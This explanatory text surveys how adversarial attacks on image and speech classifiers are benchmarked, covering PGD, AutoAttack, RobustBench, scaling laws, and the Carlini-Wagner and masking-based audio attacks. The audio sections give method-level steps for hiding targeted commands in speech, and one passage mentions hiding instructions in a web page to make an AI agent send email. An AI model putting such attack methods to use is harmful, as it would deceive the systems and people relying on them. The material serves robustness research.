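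Researchers test attacks on LibriSpeech because it has whole sentences and because developers of speech recognisers use it so much that attackers can download many trained recognisers. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a former programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, also adopted it. GARD's researchers built Armory, a public testbed that runs attacks against defences. Armory's *Scenarios* includes a speech recognition test on LibriSpeech's clean recordings. The test comes with a trained recogniser so that researchers can focus on defences, and it limits the attacker to noise at least 20 decibels quieter than the speech.

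Armory also uses LibriSpeech to test attacks on speaker identification, where the classifier has to tell who is talking. Because the full dataset is large, Armory's developers made a subset of 40 speakers, with four minutes of speech from each for training and two for testing. They also couldn't use LibriSpeech's own split, because its test speakers don't appear in the training data.

### Cost, trained models and licences

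CIFAR-10's biggest practical advantage is that experiments on it need little computing. At the usual crop, one pass through ImageNet's training set covers about 1,250 times as many colour values as one pass through CIFAR-10's. The difference in computing is smaller, because ImageNet networks usually shrink the picture in their first layers, but still very large. Adversarial training multiplies the computing needed for either dataset. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, each weight update needs about eleven times the usual work. A group with one graphics card can do this for CIFAR-10 but may well be unable to do it for ImageNet. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same reason for using MNIST alongside ImageNet: experiments on low-resolution pictures run much faster.

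Computing time also affects how many pictures researchers attack. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 15 attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures but only 1,000 from ImageNet. If a model classifies half of the attacked pictures correctly, the margin of error is about one percentage point with 10,000 pictures and about three with 1,000. Small differences between ImageNet results may therefore be due to sampling.

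Researchers use ImageNet, despite the extra computation, to find out whether a method still works with larger images and a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues, for example, treat the extension of certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, to ImageNet as evidence that they scale.

Researchers also use these datasets because trained models are available for them. Dong and colleagues picked their 16 models, half for CIFAR-10 and half for ImageNet, from those whose code and weights were public. CleverHans, Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox provide code for running attacks, but the supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* reports that each platform it covers had fewer than 10 of the paper's 15 attacks and did not use pretrained versions of the defences. RobustBench's model collection later filled much of the gap in pretrained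 models.

Shared data also make results easier to compare, which was one of the stated aims of the CIFAR-10 challenge. But shared data alone are not enough. Nearly everyone who studies model stealing uses CIFAR-10, yet *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with each other. Few of the papers stated what they assumed about the attacker.

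Open licences explain the choice of these datasets less than the other reasons do. LibriSpeech has an open licence, but ImageNet allows only non-commercial use, and the official CIFAR-10 page gives no licence. Armory's *Dataset Licensing* lists CIFAR-10 under the permissive MIT licence. It also lists an Apache licence for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, although whoever released Imagenette almost certainly didn't own the photographs. Researchers seem to care mostly about being able to download the data without paying or negotiating, which they can do for all three datasets.

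### How common are these datasets today?

The best count of dataset use covers model stealing, which means copying a model's behaviour. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* found 97 papers on model stealing, 47 of which attack image classifiers. Of those 47, 38 (about 81%) use CIFAR-10 and 21 use MNIST. CIFAR-10 is therefore the closest this field has to a default dataset, and MNIST is still common even though the 2017 survey had already called it too easy.

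Researchers were still using ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to test adversarial examples in 2026. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) proposes an attack that shapes its changes around the edges and textures in a picture. It tests the attack on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which it calls typical benchmarks, partly with defended models from RobustBench. On those ImageNet models, examples built to fool one model also fooled another 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.9% for AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. The comparison is not quite standard, because the new attack replaces the usual ℓ∞ limit with a different region of allowed changes that has the same volume. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a defence and tests it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, also with AutoAttack and models from RobustBench.

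### The case for small classification tasks

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference, make the strongest case for still attacking classifiers of tiny pictures when so many people now use chatbots. They call problems like the one on CIFAR-10 "toy" problems, and they think these are where the field can still measure progress.

Researchers argue first that it is easy to check whether an attack has produced a wrong label, whereas a harmful reply, the usual goal of an attack on a chatbot, has no formal definition.

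Researchers also limit how much an attacker can change an image, for example to 8/255 per pixel. This limit lets them compare methods and rules out trivial attacks, though Rando and colleagues don't claim that it describes real attackers. A model that fails within the limit isn't robust, though one that passes may still fail against other attacks. Studies of chatbots almost always let the attacker type anything, which makes it unclear what should count as an attack. For example, asking a chatbot to repeat a harmful text may well produce a harmful reply, but it reveals no new weakness.

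It is also clearer what a CIFAR-10 model was trained on. Each picture is a separate item that is either in the training set or not, and the models are small enough that a researcher can retrain one without a particular picture and see what changes, which is the cleanest way to test membership inference. Language models, by contrast, are trained on enormous and mostly undisclosed collections full of near-copies. A model may be able to summarize the plot of a Harry Potter novel because it was trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles, even if it was never trained on the novel, so it is hard even to define membership.

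These differences make attacks on language models harder to carry out and to repeat. Algorithms that attack image classifiers can follow the gradient back to the pixels, and they find better attacks than people do, but people still find better attacks on language models than algorithms do. Companies also often change their language models without notice. The contrast is weaker for some attacks. When an attacker hides instructions in a web page to make an AI agent send an email, success is easy to check, though there is still no clear limit on the attacker.

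Rando and colleagues argue that researchers haven't solved even the toy problem after a decade of work, so they have little hope of solving the vaguer problem of attacks on language models. The main reply, which the paper also discusses, is that researchers moved to language models because the real security problems are there, and real security problems are messy.

LibriSpeech fits the argument less well than the image datasets do, because a transcript can be partly wrong and success is therefore less clear-cut.

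### Is it mostly custom?

Researchers may also use these datasets and their rules out of habit, whether or not they match any real threat. The MNIST challenge shows how a rule can steer research. It let attackers change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, which discouraged attacks designed around any other measure of change. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) ignored the limit and built transfer attacks that changed some pixels by much more but left the digits looking almost the same. The defended network was therefore weaker than its leaderboard suggested.

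DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (GARD) makes the broader complaint that the usual tests often rely on simplistic measures, which may have little to do with security. GARD's researchers acted on this for images but stayed with LibriSpeech for speech. Their Armory software ships with CIFAR-10, but several of its main scenarios use satellite photographs or traffic signs, and each describes who the attacker is and what a human supervisor might notice.

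The objection seems right about CIFAR-10 in particular. The argument from Rando and colleagues supports using small classification tasks in general, and a set of traffic signs with fixed labels and a fixed split would serve just as well. CIFAR-10's additional advantage is mostly a decade of earlier results and trained models. These make it useful for comparing a new attack with old ones, but they give little reason to expect the result to hold for a deployed system. Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they are after real-world security or scientific understanding, and to let readers judge the paper on that basis.

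## How are attacks on image classifiers scored, and what do the scores show?

Researchers usually score an attack on an image classifier by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each one within the budget. They can't measure this exactly because there are too many possible changes to check. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 colour values take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10^3,780 different pictures. So they search with an algorithm for a change that causes an error, and count the pictures for which it finds none.

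### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which replaces the one large step of the fast gradient sign method with many small ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write each step roughly like this:

δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y)))

Here δₜ is the total change to the picture after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the step size. The search starts from a random change δ₀ within the budget. At each step, it works out which direction raises the loss for every colour value and moves every value by α in that direction. The function "proj" then brings any value that has moved too far back to the limit. (The attack raises the loss, so the "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss.)

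Bartoldson and colleagues attack training pictures with ten steps of PGD, using α = 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. If a value starts unchanged and every step pushes it in the same direction, it is 2, 4, 6 and then 8 levels (out of 255) from where it started, and it stays at 8 for the remaining steps. The three-pixel cat classifier is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and PGD would end up where the one-step attack did. A neural network's gradient changes as the picture changes, and small steps let the attack adjust.

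Adversarial training uses the same search. The training algorithm first looks for changes that raise the loss on a batch of pictures, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed pictures:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

An attack should apply the limit on changes at every step, as PGD does, not just at the end. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested this with attacks under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of all the changes, and a second limit of 16/255 on the change to any single value. When one attack ignored the second limit and had its oversized changes trimmed afterwards, it fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 46.7% of pictures. When it followed both limits throughout, it succeeded on 92.2%, because it could shift the forbidden part of the change to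 other values. For a second attack the two figures were 3.8% and 91.9%, so trimming only at the end could make the network look very robust.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If PGD finds a change within the budget that causes a misclassification, the classifier is not robust on that picture. If PGD finds none, such a change may still exist, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard under the usual norms, even for a single-layer network. In practice, exact methods therefore don't work on large networks.

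An attack can miss many of the adversarial examples that exist. Shirian and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, using a version of PGD with a total ℓ1 budget of 20. The attack fooled the classifier on 63.5% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. When they also barred any value from moving by more than 32/255, the success rate rose to 78.75%. Every change that obeys the extra rule is also allowed without it, so adversarial examples existed for at least 78.75% of the pictures in the first test, and the attack had missed them for at least 15 pictures in every hundred.

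Running an attack several times from different random starting points raises its success rate. On 700 ImageNet pictures and another network, Shirian and colleagues got 88.7% with one run and 92.4% with five.

Other researchers use certified methods to prove that, for some pictures, no allowed change can cause an error. The share of such pictures is a lower bound on the classifier's true accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues left these bounds out of RobustBench because they are often much too low, especially for networks trained without certification in mind.

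### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is meant to reduce the risk of a weak search. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss, the loss that most classifiers are trained with.
2. The same version of PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This takes the gap between the correct label's score and the best wrong one, and divides it by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100 makes no difference. A network with very large scores can have a cross-entropy gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the first attack then stalls.
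3. The targeted FAB attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and looks only at the resulting scores. It needs no gradient at all.

Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed on, and a picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Testing a strong defence therefore takes much longer than testing a weak one. Scionis and colleagues counted about 192 passes through the model per picture for a network with a robust accuracy of zero, and about 6,691 for one with a robust accuracy of 68%.

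Users of AutoAttack don't have to choose a step size or other settings, so a researcher who is inexperienced or hopes a defence will work can't easily choose bad ones. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on published defences, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for almost all of them. They also run it themselves on every model submitted to RobustBench. If someone else's attack lowers a model's score further, they list that result too.

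### Which models does RobustBench exclude?

AutoAttack works well only on certain kinds of network, so Croce and colleagues restrict what researchers can submit.

They exclude classifiers whose gradient is zero for most inputs. For example, a defence might round every colour value to a few coarse levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the loss, so PGD has no direction to follow. The picture may still have adversarial examples, but only Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, could find them, and such attacks are generally weaker.

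Croce and colleagues also exclude classifiers that behave randomly. Such a classifier may give two answers for the same picture, so it isn't clear what being "right" under every allowed change would mean. The randomness also makes the gradient noisy. Attackers often average it over many random draws, but Croce and colleagues say this isn't always enough.

The last exclusion is for classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they process a picture, perhaps to clean it up first. Computing a gradient through all the steps is difficult or takes a very large amount of computation.

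Croce and colleagues say that defences of these kinds mostly make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. They accept that excluding them may bias the leaderboard, and they plan to lift the exclusions if someone develops a reliable standard test. Until then, researchers have to design an attack for each such defence.

Wang's defence shows why this is hard. It takes a batch of pictures, groups them by the network's first prediction and averages the features in each group. It then reclassifies each picture by its distance to these averages, mixed with averages from the training data. A slight change to one picture can alter its first prediction and make the averages jump, which misleads attacks that follow the gradient. Wang found that an early version, which used only the batch averages, had hidden the gradient without making the model robust. To test the final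 version, Wang ran gradient attacks on two smoother substitutes for the model, applied the resulting pictures to the model itself, and also ran Square Attack.

### Budgets, samples and percentages

RobustBench lets an attacker change each value in an ImageNet picture by up to 4/255, half the limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. But an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by the limit makes a total change with an ℓ2 size of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.09. That is three and a half times the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10, which is about 1.74.

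Papers that test on ImageNet also use very different numbers of pictures. Shirian and colleagues used 1,000, one from each class, and Wang used 5,000, five from each. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 pictures even for CIFAR-10. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for n pictures is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or about ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 pictures and ±1.4 with 5,000. If two papers each test a defence on their own random 1,000 pictures, the scores would have to differ by about 4.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The required difference is smaller if both papers use the same pictures, because both defences tend to fail on the same hard ones.

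Subtracting an attack's success rate from 100% doesn't give the classifier's robust accuracy if the success rate covers only the pictures that the classifier got right before the attack. One defended network in the study by Shirian and colleagues correctly classified 731 of the 1,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. If an attack fooled it on 300 of those 731, the success rate would be 300/731, or 41%. The network would still get 431 of the 1,000 pictures right, so its robust accuracy would be 43.1%, not 59%.

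Success rate and robust accuracy can rank networks differently. Suppose a second network gets 900 of the 1,000 pictures right before the attack, and the attack fools it on 450 of those. The attack's success rate is higher against this network than against the first, at 50%, but the network's robust accuracy is also higher, at 45%.

### The best scores so far

In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept about 46% accuracy under the PGD attacks of the time. By 2021, the top network on RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack alone was 66.58%, and an additional attack fooled it on two more of the 10,000 images. The record rose to 71.07% in 2023 with a change to the network's architecture, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024.

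*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.28% as the highest score in July 2026, achieved by a network modified with MeanSparse, a method that alters the network's internal features after training. MeanSparse also holds the ImageNet record, 62.12% at 4/255. Both results date from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer model on the RobustBench leaderboard.

Wang reports 76.4% on CIFAR-10 for the batch-averaging defence, but this can't be counted as a new record because Wang didn't use AutoAttack. Under Wang's attack, the network from Bartoldson and colleagues scored 74.1%, slightly more than the 73.71% it got under AutoAttack, which suggests that Wang's test is a little easier. The reported gain of 2.3 points also depends on the strength of the attack that Wang designed for the defence, and a stronger one may exist.

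Networks have become harder to attack, but slowly. Under attack, the best one still misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures, even when the changes are limited to a size that people would barely notice on most of them.

### How much ordinary accuracy does robustness cost?

Papers on defences normally report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, but they rarely say how accurate a comparable undefended network would have been. To provide that comparison, Bunzel took 186 models on RobustBench and compared each one's clean accuracy with the best and median results on public leaderboards for ordinary classifiers, the best result available in the year the defence appeared, and the result for an undefended network with the same architecture. For 94 models he couldn't find a published figure for the exact architecture, so he used a similar one, and for two he found no match.

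The table gives average gaps in percentage points.

| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary classifier | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to best ordinary classifier, ten most robust models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −21.2 |
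| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

(Bunzel's tables are a better guide than his figure captions. One caption puts a ceiling of 64% on the clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models, though the top model in his own text has 93.6%.)

Comparing adversarially trained models with the best ordinary classifier overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because part of the gap comes from differences in architecture. Comparing them with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar architecture is fairer but still rough. When Bunzel kept only exact architecture matches, the CIFAR-100 gap shrank from 17.5 points to 14.0, while the two CIFAR-10 gaps grew slightly. The gaps may also be too small, because about a quarter of the models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had extra training data. Many of the ordinary networks in the comparison probably did not, and might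 have been more accurate with it.

Even the best defence adds many errors on unaltered pictures. The top defended CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4% of them wrong and the best ordinary classifier 0.5%, so a user who is never attacked would see about thirteen times as many mistakes with the defended model. Newer defences have narrowed the gap. On ImageNet, the average accuracy of robust models on unaltered pictures rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

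### Would more training solve CIFAR-10?

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why such a small dataset was still unsolved, and in particular whether researchers had just been training networks that were too small, on too little data. They fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero. E is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become.

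CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to make many more. Generated pictures vary in quality, so they let B and E depend on FID, a quality measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero if the two match. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million pictures each, using seven generator settings. Two other ways of fitting the results led to similar conclusions.

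With high-quality pictures, extra computing helps most when the network and the dataset grow at about the same rate. Earlier record networks were too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights beat a previous record holder with 267 million by about one point, using the same amount of computing for training. The network that reached 73.71% followed the same rule with more computing. It trained on 500 million pictures, about one in eight of which was a real CIFAR-10 picture.

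The law predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate as human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. That is around a billion times as many operations as their record run, which took a little over 10^21.

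The exact values shouldn't be taken too seriously because they come from an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude. The experiments also covered only one family of networks and one recipe for adversarial training, so the law can't predict how a better method would perform. MeanSparse has since added about 1.6 points on the same architecture without a billion-fold increase in computing. But solving the problem by scaling up the 2024 recipe alone would be infeasible even if the extrapolation were off by several orders of magnitude.

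### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that even a perfect classifier would score below 100%, because the attack might change some pictures so much that their original labels no longer applied. This would make a ceiling of 90% less surprising.

To check, they took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. (Going by its clean accuracy, it would have misclassified about 632 test pictures without any attack.) Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can also process images, classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals.

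On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, around 25% less than for the originals. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If the people had also classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, very close to the ceiling that the scaling law predicts.

The team classed a picture as invalid if fewer than two of the four participants chose its label and none chose it with high confidence. They found 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. The rest of the invalid pictures were too unclear to classify.

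The study supports the claim that AutoAttack at 8/255 sometimes changes an image so much that its label no longer fits, which undermines the usual justification for the budget. It is weaker evidence for the exact figure of 10%, because it tested only three researchers, who knew the purpose of the test. They also misclassified some of the original images, so by the study's own averages, perhaps three or four of their 9.5 percentage points of error had nothing to do with the attack. Some of those originals may have been mislabeled. The close match with the scaling law could be partly luck.

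Bartoldson and colleagues suggest leaving invalid pictures out of the score. This raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and their estimate of people's score from 90.46% to 96.46%. The idea is sensible but awkward to apply, because AutoAttack changes pictures differently for each network. A picture made invalid in an attack on one network might stay clear in an attack on another, so someone would have to check the pictures again for every new defence.

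Invalid pictures are probably a problem mainly when testing strong defences. Attacks on ordinary networks usually add what looks like faint noise. This doesn't work on a robust network, so the attack has to make the picture resemble another class. As defences improve, more of the remaining "errors" may be ones that people would make too.

### The "exponential misalignment" explanation

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why the scores have stayed so low. They look at the inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. Most of these inputs are not pictures of cats, or of anything else. If a network classifies a huge range of inputs as cats, any picture of a dog probably has one of those inputs nearby, and an attacker only needs to find it.

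To measure the range, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it as a cat with high confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting inputs varied in. Their main measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance in one direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 3,072 if it is spread evenly over all 3,072 directions.

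Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class had a ratio of about 10. For an ordinary network with a robust accuracy of zero, the accepted inputs had a ratio of about 3,060, so the network placed almost no restriction on what it accepted. The volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, hence the term "exponential misalignment". In a simplified model where the accepted inputs form a d-dimensional ellipsoid among D dimensions, the squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's width. An ellipsoid that fills more dimensions is therefore closer to a random picture.

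Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy accepted a narrower range of inputs, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250, about 25 times the ratio for real pictures. Most of the inputs the researchers generated looked like noise. People could recognise a few as a dog or a horse, but only among those generated from the most robust networks, in the classes with the narrowest range. The researchers found the same trend on ImageNet.

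These results help show how far the best defences still are from human vision, which a score of 75% doesn't convey. They are less convincing as proof of a cause, because adversarial training could narrow the range of accepted inputs as a side effect of making the network robust. The 90% confidence threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give only 60 to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. This difference may explain part of the trend.

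Salvatore and colleagues also write that the changes which fool networks do not fool people. That is true of most attacks on ordinary networks, but it conflicts with the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network is among the 18. For the strongest defences, the human study is better evidence, although it is small, because its participants looked at the attacked pictures. The two papers agree that today's networks remain well short of people, and Bartoldson and colleagues argue only that the target is lower than 100%.

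### Scoring average cases and whole curves

Robust accuracy counts a picture as a failure if a single allowed change causes an error, however rare such changes are. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead measure how often a classifier stays correct when the change is random. They argue that this measure is more useful for the many applications where a small risk of error is acceptable. Their benchmark covers 229 models and 13 training methods.

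A network can score far higher under random noise than under attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network stayed correct 97.64% of the time under random noise of up to 0.03 per value, slightly less than 8/255, but got no pictures right under AutoAttack. Training on randomly altered pictures raised the random-noise score to 99.12% and left the AutoAttack score at zero. Adversarial training with PGD gave scores of 99.63% and 46.34%. A network that can handle an attacker can generally handle random noise, but the reverse doesn't hold. A random-noise score is a reasonable way to judge a classifier for a camera with a poor sensor, but it provides almost no information about security.

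PRBench's noise scores also differ from its AutoAttack scores in leaving out pictures that the classifier got wrong before any noise was added. One adversarially trained network has a noise score of 99.27%, better than the ordinary network's 97.64%, but it classifies only 73.98% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 94.85%. Over all pictures, the ordinary network would be right about 93% of the time under this noise and the adversarially trained one about 73%.

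Scionis and colleagues keep the worst case but drop the single budget. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y

For the three-pixel cat, the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier is about 0.067 under ℓ∞, so the picture counts as robust at any smaller budget and as a failure at any larger one. With this number for every test picture, researchers can plot robust accuracy against budget. To rank defences, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under a defence's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses, for each picture, the result from the defence that withstood the largest perturbation.

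One study compared AutoAttack with a combination of several minimum-norm attacks on 13 defences that had not been used to choose the attacks. At the usual ℓ2 budgets, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13, and robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average. For one ImageNet defence, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination, which shows that AutoAttack's score is also only an upper bound. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

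The curves also show how much a defence depends on the norm it was trained for. Of 20 CIFAR-10 defences, the one that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked sixteenth under ℓ2, a difference that RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard would not show.

Another advantage is that researchers can stop early. More searching can only lower a defence's curve, so if a new defence is below an old one after a short search, and the old one has already been through a long search, the new one can't catch up.

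But the ranking depends on which defences are compared, because they determine the ideal curve, and adding a strong defence would change every score. All the attacks in the combination also rely on gradients, so a defence that hides its gradient would look more robust than it is. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free fourth attack to catch this problem.

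## How are attacks on speech recognisers tested on LibriSpeech?

Researchers who attack speech recognisers usually report how many words the recogniser gets wrong and how loud the attacker's noise is.

### Word error rate

The word error rate (WER) compares a recogniser's output with a reference text:

WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. If a reader says "the ship left the harbour before dawn" and the recogniser outputs "a ship left harbour before the dawn", it has replaced the first "the" with "a", left out the second "the" and inserted another before "dawn". Three errors in seven words give a WER of 43%. A recogniser that outputs nothing has a WER of 100%, because it has deleted every word, and insertions can push the WER above 100%.

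In an untargeted attack, the reference text is what the speaker said, and the attacker wants a high WER. In a targeted attack, the reference text is the attacker's own sentence, and the attacker wants a low WER. Suppose an attacker alters the recording of the ship sentence to get "send the money to my other account", and the recogniser outputs "send the money to my other count". The attack nearly worked, with a WER of 14% against the attacker's sentence and 100% against the true one.

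Studies of targeted attacks usually also report a success rate, the share of clips for which the output matches the attacker's sentence exactly. By this stricter measure, an output with "count" instead of "account" is a failure. An exact-match rule makes less sense for untargeted attacks, because almost any noise will change a letter somewhere. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner point out in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that turning "sentence" into "sentense" is of little use to an attacker. Recognisers typically get 2 to 6% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test set even without an attack, so the WER under an untargeted attack means little unless the study also gives the WER without it.

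### Signal-to-noise ratio

Most recent studies measure the noise by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

Here x is the recording, δ is the noise the attacker adds, and ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. At 20 dB, the recording's norm is 10 times the noise's, so the noise has a hundredth of the recording's energy. At 30 dB, the recording's norm is about 32 times the noise's, so the noise has a thousandth of the energy. Because the SNR is relative, an attacker may add more noise to a loud recording than to a quiet one.

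In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) treat a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB as roughly the point where noise stops interfering with comprehension, and noise at 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible. They misprint the formula for this ratio by putting the 20 inside the logarithm, which would turn 20 dB into 2.3 dB. But their rule for setting the noise limit matches the standard formula, and they print the formula correctly in an earlier paper, *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021).

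### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Most targeted attacks tested on LibriSpeech derive from one that Carlini and Wagner presented in *Audio Adversarial Examples* and tested on different data. They attacked DeepSpeech, which divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a "blank" symbol. It then merges repeated symbols and removes the blanks to produce text, so the frames "a a b – – b", where "–" is the blank, become "abb".

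Many different sequences of frames give the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs. The negative logarithm of this sum is called the CTC loss (for connectionist temporal classification). Developers train DeepSpeech by changing its weights to lower the loss on the true transcript. Carlini and Wagner instead keep the weights fixed and change the sound to lower the loss on a phrase t of their choice:

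minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), with the peak of δ at or below a limit τ

The constant c sets how heavily the attack weights producing the phrase relative to keeping the noise small. Whenever the attack finds noise that works, it lowers τ and continues until it can't find quieter noise that works.

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips in Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and picked ten wrong sentences as targets for each. Their attack made DeepSpeech transcribe the exact target in all 1,000 cases. The added noise was 31 dB below the recording on average, and between 15 and 45 dB below it in 95% of cases. Longer targets needed slightly louder noise, about 0.1 dB for each extra letter. The attack also worked on clips of classical music, with noise 20 dB below the music, and it could hide speech by making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing.

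These decibel figures compare the loudest sample of the noise with the loudest sample of the recording, so they are not SNRs. Because speech has brief peaks and many quiet passages, the SNR can be much lower. For example, if a recording's loudest sample is 1,000, its typical (root-mean-square) sample is 200, and the noise stays at 28 throughout, the noise is 31 dB below the recording by Carlini and Wagner's measure, but the SNR is only 17 dB.

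### Hiding the noise under the speech

People could often hear Carlini and Wagner's noise. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made it harder to hear by using auditory masking: a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. Their attack can add fairly strong noise where the speech is loud and almost none where it is quiet. It first works out how much noise each part of the recording can hide:

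1. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second, and computes how much energy each window has at each frequency.
2. It looks for "maskers", peaks that are loud enough to hear and are the loudest sound within a narrow band around them.
3. For each masker, it uses a standard model of hearing to estimate how loud another sound could be at nearby frequencies before people would notice it.
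4. It combines these estimates with the quietest sound people can hear in silence. This gives a masking threshold for every frequency in the window.

The attack then adds a penalty to the loss for any noise above the threshold. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, noise of 46 dB adds a penalty of 6 and noise of 35 dB adds none. The attack averages these penalties over all frequencies and minimises

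loss on the attacker's sentence + α · masking penalty

Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimise both terms from the start, because large noise is difficult to push below the masking threshold, so they ran the attack in two stages. In the first, they ignored masking (α = 0) and looked for small noise that produces the sentence, much as Carlini and Wagner did. In the second, they dropped the limit on the noise's peak and turned on the masking penalty, starting α at a small value such as 0.05. They raised α every 20 steps if the attack still worked, to make the noise less audible, and lowered it every 50 steps if the attack had stopped working.

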